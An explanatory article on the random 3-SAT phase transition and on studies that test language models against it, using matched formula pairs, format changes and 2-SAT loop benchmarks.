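In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor drew attention to such transitions in several problems that are hard in the worst case, including satisfiability, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. Most random instances of these problems are easy. They argued that the hard ones cluster around a critical value of some parameter, which for satisfiability is the density.

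Mitchell, Selman and Levesque measured the effect for 3-SAT in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992). They ran a backtracking solver on random formulas of 20, 40 and 50 variables and counted its recursive calls. The count was low at low densities, peaked near a density of 4.3, where about half of the formulas were satisfiable, and then fell again. The peak grew steeply with the number of variables. Hazra and colleagues plotted running times for MiniSAT, a more modern solver, and their plot has the same peak.

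This easy-hard-easy pattern comes from how much a solver's mistakes matter and how soon it detects them. At low density, so many assignments work that a poor choice rarely rules out all of them. Near the threshold, solutions are scarce, and a bad choice may lead to a conflict only after many further choices. At high density, each trial value leaves many clauses with a single open literal, so propagation reaches a conflict after only a few choices. High-density problems are easy only relative to those near the threshold, which have much longer refutations. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed density above the threshold, refutations by resolution still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

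### Counting the expected solutions

A short calculation gives a rough idea of where the threshold must lie. A clause with three literals fails only if all three are false, which happens for one in eight settings of its variables. Any given assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and it satisfies m independent clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments of n variables, so the average number of solutions is

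2^n × (7/8)^m

For ten variables and 43 clauses this is 1,024 × 0.0032, or about 3.3. Other densities give:

| Density | Clauses (ten variables) | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 269 |
| 2 | 20 | 71 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 |
| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.02 |

A satisfiable formula has at least one solution, so the share of satisfiable formulas cannot exceed the average number of solutions per formula. At density 6, ten-variable formulas have an average of about 0.34 solutions, so at most 34% of them are satisfiable.

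At a fixed density α, each extra variable multiplies the average number of satisfying assignments by 2 × (7/8)^α. This factor equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that density, the average tends to zero as n grows, and so does the share of satisfiable formulas. The threshold can therefore be no higher than about 5.19.

The true value is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions can keep the average high even when nearly all the others are unsatisfiable. With 1,000 variables and a density of 5, formulas have more than 100 billion solutions on average, but almost all of them have none. Solutions tend to come in large groups. If an assignment satisfies a formula and 30 of its variables can each take either value without breaking any clause, whatever values the other 29 take, the formula has at least a billion solutions. Locating the threshold therefore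 takes a finer method, and Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina used one from statistical physics to obtain 4.267 in 2006.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Solving time at the peak rises so fast with the number of variables that many theorists expected every method to need exponential time. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated this as the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. Under the hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas of n variables. If c were 0.1, adding 100 variables would multiply the time by 1,024.

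AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is, up to a polynomial factor, 2 raised to a constant multiple of n × log log n / √(log n). For any constant c > 0, that exponent is smaller than cn once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

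Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm that does both. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on October 16, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Simpler proofs followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

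The refutation concerns how the necessary time grows as formulas become larger without limit, so it doesn't change how long formulas of a practical size take to solve or the peaks that Mitchell, Selman and Levesque measured. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate when the algorithm starts to do better than trying every assignment. Even the faster of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. On a ten-variable formula, it would go through the 1,024 assignments.

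The new bound grows faster than any polynomial, so it also doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Fortnow points out that the algorithm is no improvement even for some other well-known problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The theoretical limit on written steps therefore still holds, so a transformer that writes polynomially many steps cannot solve every 3-SAT formula unless P equals NP.

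### The menu test

Hazra and colleagues used the phase transition to test language models. They generated 60,000 formulas with three to ten variables and densities from 1 to 11, then drew about 5,000 at random for their experiments. They used MiniSAT to label each formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and another program to count its solutions.

The prompts present the formulas in two forms. In the menu version, each variable is a food and each clause is a person. "Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie" stands for the clause (nachos or ratatouille or not pie), so Jay is content if the group orders nachos, orders ratatouille or leaves out pie. The model has to list the foods to order and those to leave out so that everyone is content, or return two empty lists if no choice works. The formula version uses lists of numbers, where [-3, 1, -4] means (not x3 or x1 or not x4). Each version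 includes a decision task and a search task.

The five main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. All date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger models have since replaced them. R1 was the only reasoning model, and Hazra and colleagues chose it partly because DeepSeek publishes its reasoning traces, whereas other companies hid theirs or showed them only on a website.

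On the search task, the four ordinary models did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region around the threshold. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help them there. R1's accuracy dropped too, but it still did better in the hard region than the other four did in the easy regions. Results on the decision task were similar. In a smaller comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, also outperformed the ordinary models. Among Qwen models trained on R1's outputs, accuracy generally rose with size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

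These results changed the group's conclusion. A year earlier, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato et al., 2024) had reported the same kind of test on GPT-4 Turbo and five weaker models. GPT-4 Turbo also fell to about 10% in the hard region of the search task, and the group concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning. After testing R1, they wrote that R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying method.

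When GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate each menu into a formula and pass it to MiniSAT, the combination solved nearly 100% of problems at every density. The model's difficulty in the hard region therefore came from working out the consequences of the conditions, not from understanding the menu wording.

### A rule that produces the same curve without search

A model can produce an easy-hard-easy curve without any search, even though such a curve resembles a solver's and Hazra and colleagues described GPT-4 Turbo's as solver-like in 2024. For example, a rule can count whether each variable appears more often plain or negated, set it to match the majority and never revise the choice. By a rough estimate, this rule has about an 80% chance of finding a valid assignment for a random ten-variable formula at density 1, 45% at density 2, 25% at density 3 and a little under 10% at density 4.3.

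Above the threshold, a model can score well by returning an empty answer, which the search task counts as correct when the formula is unsatisfiable. The expected number of solutions implies that at least 66% of ten-variable formulas are unsatisfiable at density 6, and almost 98% at density 8. As density increases, a model that tallies on short problems and returns nothing on long ones would therefore score high, then about 10%, then high again.

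The models' written answers sometimes resemble the two halves of this rule. Hazra and colleagues found that some answers to the menu problems began by tallying how many people liked or disliked each food. In the formula version, models sometimes described how a solver would proceed, declared the problem too large to do by hand and returned an empty answer. They did this more often with larger formulas. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a long prompt as a sign of unsatisfiability.

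Results from the weaker models of 2024 support this reading of what happens at high densities. Their accuracy did not recover above the threshold as GPT-4 Turbo's did, and they were also worse at recognising unsatisfiable formulas. The recovery seems to depend on how readily a model answers "unsatisfiable". Worked examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at low densities and lowered it at high ones, perhaps because the examples made it more likely to propose an assignment.

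The drop to 10% near the threshold is fair evidence that the ordinary models did little effective search there, but their success on either side of it is not evidence that they searched in those regions. R1 must have done something that took more of the conditions into account, because neither a tally without revision nor giving up can do well near the threshold, where many of the formulas have solutions.

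### Accuracy and the share of solutions

Near the threshold, a formula has few solutions, so a model might fail there because a guess is less likely to be right. Hazra and colleagues found that the ordinary models' accuracy, unlike R1's, depended on the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, both inside and outside the hard region.

Formula size also confounds this comparison. At a density of about 4.3, the average share of assignments that satisfy a formula is roughly 18% for three variables and 0.3% for ten. In the 2024 data, the largest share in the hard region was about 40%, which a ten-variable formula at that density would almost never reach, so the formulas with large shares must be mostly small ones. The ordinary models may therefore have done worse at small shares because the formulas had more variables and clauses, not only because guessing became harder.

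The same mixture makes R1's result more impressive, since its accuracy held level even though formulas with smaller shares of satisfying assignments tended to be larger. It is less clear that this makes R1 resemble a classical solver, as Hazra and colleagues propose. A correct solver gets every formula right whatever the share, but it usually takes longer when solutions are scarce. Comparing R1's trace lengths at different shares, with the number of variables and clauses fixed, would test the resemblance better.

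### The 2-SAT and Horn controls

Hazra and colleagues repeated the test on two easier kinds of formula that also have a threshold: random 2-SAT formulas, and Horn formulas with clauses of one or three literals. Random 2-SAT formulas switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at a density of 1. R1 was almost perfect on both kinds, with no drop near the threshold. The ordinary models did worse around the 2-SAT threshold and showed no clear pattern on Horn formulas.

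Of the three kinds of formula, R1 failed often only on 3-SAT, which is also the only kind that can require several trial assumptions at once. This pattern is consistent with R1 drawing forced conclusions reliably but making mistakes when it has to manage branches.

The ordinary models' scores are harder to interpret because most of the control formulas were unsatisfiable. Only 4,860 of the 29,600 2-SAT formulas and 5,036 of the 31,200 Horn formulas were satisfiable, so a model that always returned an empty answer would be right about 84% of the time on either pool. The 2-SAT densities also started at 1, which left no range below the large-formula threshold to compare with the dip. A model that tended to answer "unsatisfiable" would lose accuracy at the low end of the range, where most of the satisfiable formulas are, and a drop caused by harder reasoning would look much the same.

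### What R1 wrote while solving

To find out how R1 reached its answers, Hazra and colleagues annotated some of its traces by hand and compared the steps with known search algorithms. In the formula version, they recognised most parts of a backtracking solver. R1 looked for clauses with a single literal and for variables that appear only unnegated or only negated. It tended to pick variables that occur often, checked what a value would imply before choosing it, and then derived the assignments that followed from it. When it reached a conflict, it identified the earlier choice responsible and returned to it.

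One published example shows R1 and GPT-4o on the same satisfiable formula with ten variables. GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and set a variable whenever a clause needed one. At the eighteenth clause, (not x10 or x5 or x4), its earlier choices had made all three literals false, and it declared the formula unsatisfiable without reconsidering those choices. R1 set x6 to true, found that two clauses then required opposite values of x1, and went back to try x6 false. It later changed x5, x4 and x10 as well.

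R1 still got the answer wrong, and the example shows both of its main failures. It stopped searching early. After several dead ends, it wrote that every path it had tried led to a contradiction and concluded that the formula might be unsatisfiable, although it had not explored part of the search tree. It also lost track of assignments. After backtracking, it treated x3 as still set, although it had withdrawn the choice that led to that value, and it treated a clause that was already satisfied as forcing a conclusion. In another problem, it checked only 47 of the 48 clauses.

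The two failures affect the score differently. If R1 forgets a clause, it may return an assignment that does not work, which the checker will reject. If it stops searching early and answers "unsatisfiable", it will almost always be right at high density. Near the threshold, it will be wrong about as often as the unsearched part contains a solution. Some of R1's correct answers on unsatisfiable formulas may therefore come from a partial search followed by a guess.

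R1's search was less orderly in the menu version. It had trouble turning people's preferences into clauses, and in one example it reported finding a satisfying menu for an unsatisfiable problem. Hazra and colleagues take this to mean that its method depends partly on a familiar format. But a systematic searcher might also do worse on the menus because long names and sentences make the clauses harder to track.

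### How far a trace shows the method

A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this with prompts in which the correct option for every example question was "(A)". The models often switched to "(A)" on the next question and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. R1 could likewise have learned to write text that looks like backtracking while reaching its answer some other way.

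There is indirect evidence that R1's written search helps it. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. V3 was among the models that fell to about 10% in the hard region. Since the two share a base, R1's advantage most likely comes from the long working it learned to write, although the extra training may have changed other things. R1 also had a higher limit of 32,000 tokens for its trace, while the other models had 8,000 to 16,000 for their entire output. But the other models' answers hardly changed in length as the problems grew, so the limit probably made little difference.

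Hazra and colleagues present R1's longer traces in the hard region as a sign of deeper reasoning, but trace length is weaker evidence than this suggests. R1 wrote more as density increased, and its traces stayed long at high density, where a solver's work falls. They attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before accepting that a formula was unsatisfiable. However, the number of clauses also rises with density, so a model that only reread every clause would also write more.

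Satisfiability traces can be checked more strictly, because a program can test every step. It can confirm that each forced conclusion follows from a clause and the current values, and that the model declares a problem unsatisfiable only after closing every branch. A tester could also change one value in the middle of a trace and let the model continue. If the trace guides the answer, the later steps should follow from the altered value. Hazra and colleagues did neither, and they do not report how often each behavior appeared. Their annotated traces show that R1 could write out most of the operations of a search, but not how many of its correct answers depended on those operations.

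### The blurred threshold in small formulas

The argument that the hard region forces a model to reason depends on how large formulas behave, but ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments. About a third of the formulas in the pool had five variables or fewer, which allow at most 32. Pan and colleagues' hand-built transformer needed fewer than 500 tokens of written search for random formulas with 20 variables, so a ten-variable formula near the threshold is hard only compared with ten-variable formulas further from it.

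On formulas this small, R1 could also succeed by proposing a complete assignment, looking for clauses that fail and changing one variable at a time to repair them. Hazra and colleagues saw some of this local search in a menu trace. Local search uses the conditions of the problem, so it isn't a shallow heuristic. But it cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, and success on satisfiable formulas alone would not distinguish local search from backtracking.

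The transition from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is gradual at this size. With three variables there are only eight possible clauses, and each rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight clauses. With 13 random clauses, a density of 4.33, that happens 14% of the time. It happens half the time only at about 19 or 20 clauses, a density of about 6.5. Across the whole pool, unsatisfiable formulas appeared at densities as low as 2.6 and satisfiable ones at densities as high as 11. Plotting all sizes together by density therefore mixes formulas that are below the transition for their size with formulas that are above it.

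A ten-variable problem has 10 clauses at density 1 and 110 at density 11, so the denser prompt is about eleven times as long, and its answer is nearly always "unsatisfiable". The main plots therefore cannot show whether a change in accuracy with density comes from the search required, the length of the prompt or the likely answer.

The formulas already in the pool could partly distinguish a model that judges by the number of clauses from one that works through them. A formula with 40 clauses has a density of 10 if it has four variables and 4 if it has ten. The average number of solutions is 0.08 with four variables and 4.9 with ten. A model that judges by the number of clauses should call both groups unsatisfiable about equally often. If it works through the clauses, it should call almost all of the four-variable formulas unsatisfiable and find solutions for many of the others. A model could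 still use the number of variables as a cue, and formulas of equal size and density can differ in how hard they are to refute.

Larger formulas would remove the objections that depend on size. A formula with 50 variables and 215 clauses has about 10^15 possible assignments, too many to try them all, and the majority tally would succeed only a few times in a million. The transition is also much sharper at that size. A model that found valid assignments for most of the satisfiable formulas would have to be searching in some form, whatever its trace looked like.

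## Pairs of formulas that differ by one edit

In a density sweep, a model can score well by giving the usual answer for each density. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) encountered this problem while testing twelve language models in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, so they replaced the sweep with pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not.

### A sweep in which most models answered "satisfiable"

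Their sweep used 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, while Hazra and colleagues tested formulas with at most ten. They generated 320 formulas at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5), which span the satisfiability threshold, and labelled them with MiniSAT. They asked for a verdict, a satisfying assignment if one existed, and the number of branches (trial values) and conflicts encountered during the search.

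Most models answered "satisfiable" at nearly every density. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at density 3.5, where all the formulas were satisfiable, and close to zero at density 5.0 and above, where almost none were. Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as density rose, and it fell later and more gradually than the share of formulas that were actually satisfiable.

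The usual scores mean little here. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the weakest of the better-scoring models, was in the second tier with the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-reasoner, with an F1 score of around 0.5 for detecting unsatisfiable formulas. F1 combines the share of unsatisfiable formulas a model identifies with the share of its "unsatisfiable" answers that are correct. When every formula is unsatisfiable, a model that answers "unsatisfiable" at random one time in three also gets 0.5.

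The models' reported branch counts also differed from a solver's. MiniSAT's median number of branches peaked near the threshold, while the models' counts mostly stayed low or varied without a clear pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku's counts rose sharply, but its verdicts did not track the true answers. These counts are weak evidence about search, because a model can report a number without counting anything. Zhang, Chen and Chen left them out of their later analysis.

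### How the pairs are made

To build the pairs, they first generated formulas with 5 to 140 variables at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, 70 for each size. These densities lie below the threshold, so a model that judges by density will wrongly call the kept formulas satisfiable. Accuracy on these formulas dropped sharply starting at 25 variables.

The program then made a satisfiable partner for each unsatisfiable formula. It first flipped one literal in a randomly chosen clause, for example from x to "not x". If that did not make the formula satisfiable, it replaced a literal with a different variable, and if that also failed, it deleted a clause. MiniSAT checked satisfiability after each edit.

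The formula (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or z), (not x or not z) is unsatisfiable, but if the last literal changes from "not z" to "z", setting x and z to true satisfies it. Both versions have the same length, variables and density, so a model can't use these features to tell them apart.

A satisfiable formula made by a single edit to an unsatisfiable one is also hard to solve by guessing. Any assignment that satisfies the new formula must falsify the original version of the edited clause, since otherwise it would satisfy the original formula too. Only one in eight assignments falsifies a three-literal clause, so at most one in eight satisfies the new formula, and usually far fewer do.

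Pairs of this kind predate the tests on language models. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to get a satisfiable partner. They trained a small network called NeuroSAT on these pairs because, in many other collections of formulas, crude statistics can predict whether a formula is satisfiable.

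### The Accurate Differentiation Rate

Zhang, Chen and Chen score the pairs with the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which a model gets both verdicts right. Let r_S be the share of satisfiable formulas it gets right and r_U the share of unsatisfiable ones. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so the ADR cannot exceed the smaller of the two. The model misses the satisfiable formula in a share 1 − r_S of pairs and the unsatisfiable one in a share 1 − r_U. At worst these misses fall in different pairs, which leaves r_S + r_U − 1. Therefore

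max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U)

If the two answers in a pair are independent, the ADR equals r_S × r_U. Some simple cases show how it differs from ordinary accuracy:

| Way of answering | r_S | r_U | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent fair coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Satisfiable" at random 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
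| Always right on satisfiable formulas, right on 60% of the others | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A model with an ADR of 0.1 scores below random guessing, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is worse than chance at telling the formulas apart, since it may just favor one answer.

The ADR is lower than accuracy even for a model with no hidden weakness, because getting both problems in a pair right is harder than getting one right. Zhang, Chen and Chen edited graph-colouring problems into pairs and report that GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 but an ADR of 0.60. They take this as a sign that ordinary scores overstate its reasoning. However, GPT-5's recall was 0.76 on one class, which implies 0.78 on the other. If its errors on the two problems in a pair were independent, the expected ADR would be the product of these recalls, 0.59, which is close to the reported 0.60.

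Comparing the ADR with that product is more informative. A rule based only on size gives both members of a pair the same answer, so its ADR is zero. If the rule gives "satisfiable" for half the pairs and "unsatisfiable" for the rest, the product is still 0.25. An ADR well below the product therefore suggests that the model relies on a cue the two formulas share.

### Results by size

The models' ADR was mostly high with five or ten variables and fell as the formulas grew. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5, and many had an ADR below 0.2. Reasoning models still scored higher than non-reasoning models.

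GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables. An extra run at 50 variables gave 0.35, but only about 20% of the attempts finished before they timed out. So both formulas can have been finished in at most about 20% of pairs, and the 0.35 cannot be a share of all pairs. If the run used the usual 70 pairs, at most about 14 were complete, and GPT-5 got at most about five of them right. The finished attempts may also have been the easier ones, or ones in which the model gave up early. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how its reasoning changes with size.

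Zhang, Chen and Chen also tested the other models unevenly. They ran o1 and DeepSeek-reasoner at 75 variables but not at 60, and most of the rest at 60 but not at 75, mainly to save money. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5, solved every problem up to level six of a graded SAT set on which most models failed from level three.

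The group also made 70 pairs of 2-SAT formulas at each of five sizes from 5 to 50 variables. GPT-5's ADR stayed high at every size it attempted. DeepSeek-reasoner's dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely above ten variables because it kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 could evidently keep track of 50 variables when the problem did not require nested trial assumptions, which suggests that branching caused much of its trouble with 3-SAT. But 2-SAT formulas near their threshold have about one clause per variable, compared with about four for 3-SAT, so GPT-5 probably also had less text to work through.

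### Does a low rate mean a shallow heuristic?

Zhang, Chen and Chen interpret a high ADR as reasoning about the constraints, much as a solver does, and a low one as a sign of shallow heuristics. The first interpretation is safer, because no rule based on length or density can score 0.79 on these pairs, as GPT-5 did at 25 variables. GPT-5 must therefore have worked out many of the consequences.

A low ADR has more possible causes, including accumulated errors. A reasoner that is 99.9% accurate per step would score 0.79 if a pair took about 235 steps and 0.35 if it took about 1,050. Step counts of this order are realistic, since MiniSAT drew over a hundred forced conclusions per problem and backtracked almost ten times on Selsam and colleagues' 40-variable formulas. Solving work grows so fast with size that a fourfold increase between 25 and 50 variables is plausible. A reasoner that searches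 faithfully could therefore show the same decline.

The direction of a model's errors is more informative than its error rate. A search that stops before finding a satisfying assignment gives no grounds for answering "satisfiable", so a model that searches should err mainly by calling satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT did this. It got 96% of unsatisfiable formulas right but only 73% of satisfiable ones, and Selsam and colleagues could read a valid assignment out of its internal values for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Most of the language models instead tended to call unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. To make that error, a model must either not check its assignment or check it incorrectly, and a model that does this for almost every large formula is probably not checking much.

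Other tests found the same bias toward answering "satisfiable". *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned formulas into 2,100 story puzzles. The strongest model tested, o4-mini, got 65% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles right, where guessing would get 50%. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) found that Llama and OLMo models often called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, while two Qwen3 models got nearly all of them right. When models answered wrongly, they mostly tested candidate assignments in their written reasoning and seldom looked for contradictions.

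Sourav and Balwani then used prompts to try to change how Llama3-70B solved the problems. The model had answered 13.3% of a set of unsatisfiable formulas correctly. It got 10% right when asked to try again more carefully, and 85% when told to split into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions. A low score therefore need not be the limit of how often the model can give the right verdict.

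But that prompt also told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and Sourav and Balwani reran the model only on unsatisfiable formulas, so it may have simply switched its default answer. Matched pairs could show which happened. If the new prompt made the model search for contradictions properly, it would still recognise the satisfiable formula in each pair, whereas a model that had only switched its default would call that formula unsatisfiable too.

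Checking whether models produce valid witnesses, meaning assignments that satisfy the formula, would also help to separate the explanations. Zhang, Chen and Chen report that models with a higher ADR produced them more often, but give no coefficient in the main text. Stronger models would tend to do better on both measures anyway. A stricter score would count a satisfiable formula as correct only if the model's assignment works, since in structured 2-SAT tests a model can give the right verdict with an invalid assignment.

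### The same formulas as networks and packing problems

Zhang, Chen and Chen also converted their 3-SAT pairs into two other kinds of problem with the same answers. One is vertex cover, which asks whether a set of at most k points in a network touches every link. The other asks whether objects fit into a three-dimensional grid under placement rules. A model that reasons about the underlying constraints should give the same answer before and after the conversion.

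Their abstract reports agreement above 80% for most models. Pooled over all models, the verdicts matched in 75.3% of cases for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. When the vertex-cover and formula verdicts differed, the formula verdict was correct 73% of the time, compared with 53% for packing.

High agreement does not require any reasoning, though. A model that answers "satisfiable" at random 90% of the time will give both versions of a problem the same answer 82% of the time. Many models lean towards "satisfiable", so the agreement figures may mostly measure that lean.

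GPT-5 is the more useful case because it did well on the formulas. At 25 variables, its ADR fell from 0.79 to about 0.27 when the same problems appeared as vertex cover. That could mean its method depends on the familiar format, but the converted problems are also much bigger, which gives it far more chances to make a mistake. In the textbook conversion, each variable becomes two linked points, each clause becomes a triangle, and each corner of a triangle is linked to the point for its literal. A formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network of 350 points and 625 links.

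### SATQuest and the effect of format

In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the format without enlarging the problem so much. They generated 140 pairs with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. To make each pair, they flipped literals in an unsatisfiable formula until it became satisfiable, so the two formulas may differ by several flips. Their decision task counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right, so its score is the same measure as the ADR.

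Each formula appears in four formats. Two are formal: mathematical notation and DIMACS, the lists of numbers that SAT solvers read. In the story format, each friend is happy if a chef bakes at least one of several cookies. In the dual story, each friend is unhappy only if the chef bakes every cookie in a disliked combination, which is logically the same condition. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, in percent, for six of the nine models, all from 2025 or earlier:

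| Model | Notation: satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Both | Dual story: satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 89 | 87 | 78 | 75 | 75 | 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 94 | 81 | 76 | 81 | 74 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 95 | 66 | 63 | 99 | 68 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 32 | 31 | 66 | 52 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91 | 11 | 9 | 17 | 76 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 11 | 10 | 15 | 90 | 11 |

The two Qwen2.5 models favor "unsatisfiable" in the dual story and "satisfiable" in the other format, perhaps because the dual story is all about dislikes. Their preference for "satisfiable" therefore depends on the wording. The smaller model would have scored 90% on a test that used only unsatisfiable formulas in the dual story. Requiring a model to answer both formulas in a pair correctly reveals the guessing in either format.

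When the formulas are in mathematical notation, the score for getting both answers right is within two percentage points of the product of the two separate scores for seven of the nine models, so it adds little if a test already reports the separate scores. It also gives no sign that these models relied on a cue common to both formulas, such as the number of clauses. Qwen2.5-32B's few "unsatisfiable" answers look more like random guesses that favor "satisfiable".

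When the task was to find a satisfying assignment, R1 scored 76% in notation, 67% in DIMACS and 57% in the story format. QwQ-32B fell further, from 85% in notation to 75% in DIMACS and 39% in the story format, while o3-mini did slightly better in the story format (90%) than in notation (86%). In the DIMACS transcripts that Zhao and colleagues examined, R1 and QwQ sometimes misread a clause as requiring all its literals to be true, which can make even a careful search fail.

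SATQuest also asks for something closer to evidence of unsatisfiability: a set of clauses that contradict one another but stop doing so if any one is removed. When formulas were given in notation, o3-mini recognised 66% of the unsatisfiable ones but found such a set for only 14%. The gap overstates how often it guessed, because a valid refutation may use more clauses than necessary and so not qualify as such a set, and about a fifth of its answers to this task were in the wrong format.

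Training on one format helped with larger formulas in that format but did little for the other formats. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for finding satisfying assignments to formulas of three to eight variables in mathematical notation. On the test set, which goes up to 16 variables, its score rose from 13% to 71% in that notation but fell from 4% to under 1% when the same formulas were written as stories about cookies.

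## 2-SAT problems with contradictions of adjustable length

The maker of an edited pair of formulas knows that one of them contains a contradiction, but usually not how long it is. In 2-SAT the maker can choose the length, because every contradiction is a loop of implications, and a program can generate a loop of a chosen length. Es-sebbani and colleagues built a benchmark around such loops and added several families of satisfiable 2-SAT formulas for comparison.

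### The implication graph

A clause with two literals amounts to two implications. If (x or y) holds and x is false, then y must be true, and if y is false, then x must be true. The implication graph has a point for every literal and an arrow for every such implication. The arrows come in mirror pairs: whenever one runs from p to q, another runs from "not q" to "not p". The four-clause contradiction in x, y and z gives eight arrows:

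| Clause | Arrows |
|---|---|
| (x or y) | not x → y, not y → x |
| (x or not y) | not x → not y, y → x |
| (not x or z) | x → z, not z → not x |
| (not x or not z) | x → not z, z → not x |

If x is true, the third clause makes z true, and the fourth then makes x false, so x cannot be true. If x is false, the first clause makes y true, and the second then makes x true, so x cannot be false either. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. The same argument works for any variable that leads to its own negation and back, however many arrows each path contains.

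Conversely, a formula without such a loop always has a solution. To find one, we pick a variable that has no value yet. At least one of its two literals does not lead to its own negation. We make that literal, p, true, along with everything it leads to. This cannot cause a clash. If p led to both q and "not q", the mirror of the second path would run from q to "not p", so p would lead to its own negation. The literal p also cannot lead to a literal q that an earlier round made false, because "not q" would then have led to "not p" and given p's variable a value in that round. Repeating the procedure gives every variable a value without changing any value set earlier.

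### How the generator lengthens a loop

The generator picks L variables and a sign for each, which gives the literals ℓ1 to ℓL. It then joins them in two chains. One runs from ℓ1 through ℓ2 and so on up to ℓk, and ends at "not ℓ1". The other runs from "not ℓ1" through the remaining literals and back to ℓ1. Each arrow becomes one clause, so the loop has L + 1 clauses. The formula in x, y and z is the case L = 3, k = 2. One of the benchmark's own examples has L = 5 and k = 3:

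(not v1 or not v2), (v2 or v3), (not v3 or not v1), (v1 or v4), (not v4 or not v5), (v5 or v1)

Here v1 implies "not v2", which implies v3, which implies "not v1". The second chain runs from "not v1" to v4, then to "not v5", and back to v1. Removing any one of the six clauses breaks the loop and makes the formula satisfiable.

Lengthening the loop adds steps but no nesting, as in any 2-SAT contradiction. The tester can also shuffle the clauses or change k, which changes how close the chains are in length. Filler clauses lengthen the text without affecting the contradiction. They use new variables, each of which always appears with the same sign, so a solver can satisfy all the filler at once.

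For each setting, Es-sebbani and colleagues generated ten formulas and wrote each one in six fixed wordings, about topics such as lit rooms, open doors and party guests. They prompted the model to think step by step, give a satisfying assignment if one existed and finish with yes or no.

### Verdicts on loops of 5 to 100 clauses

The tests covered seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier. Llama-3.3-70B is an ordinary chat model and the other six are reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of loops that each one correctly called unsatisfiable, with the two chains about equally long:

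| Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMo-3.1-32B | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Phi-4-reasoning | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 68.3 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
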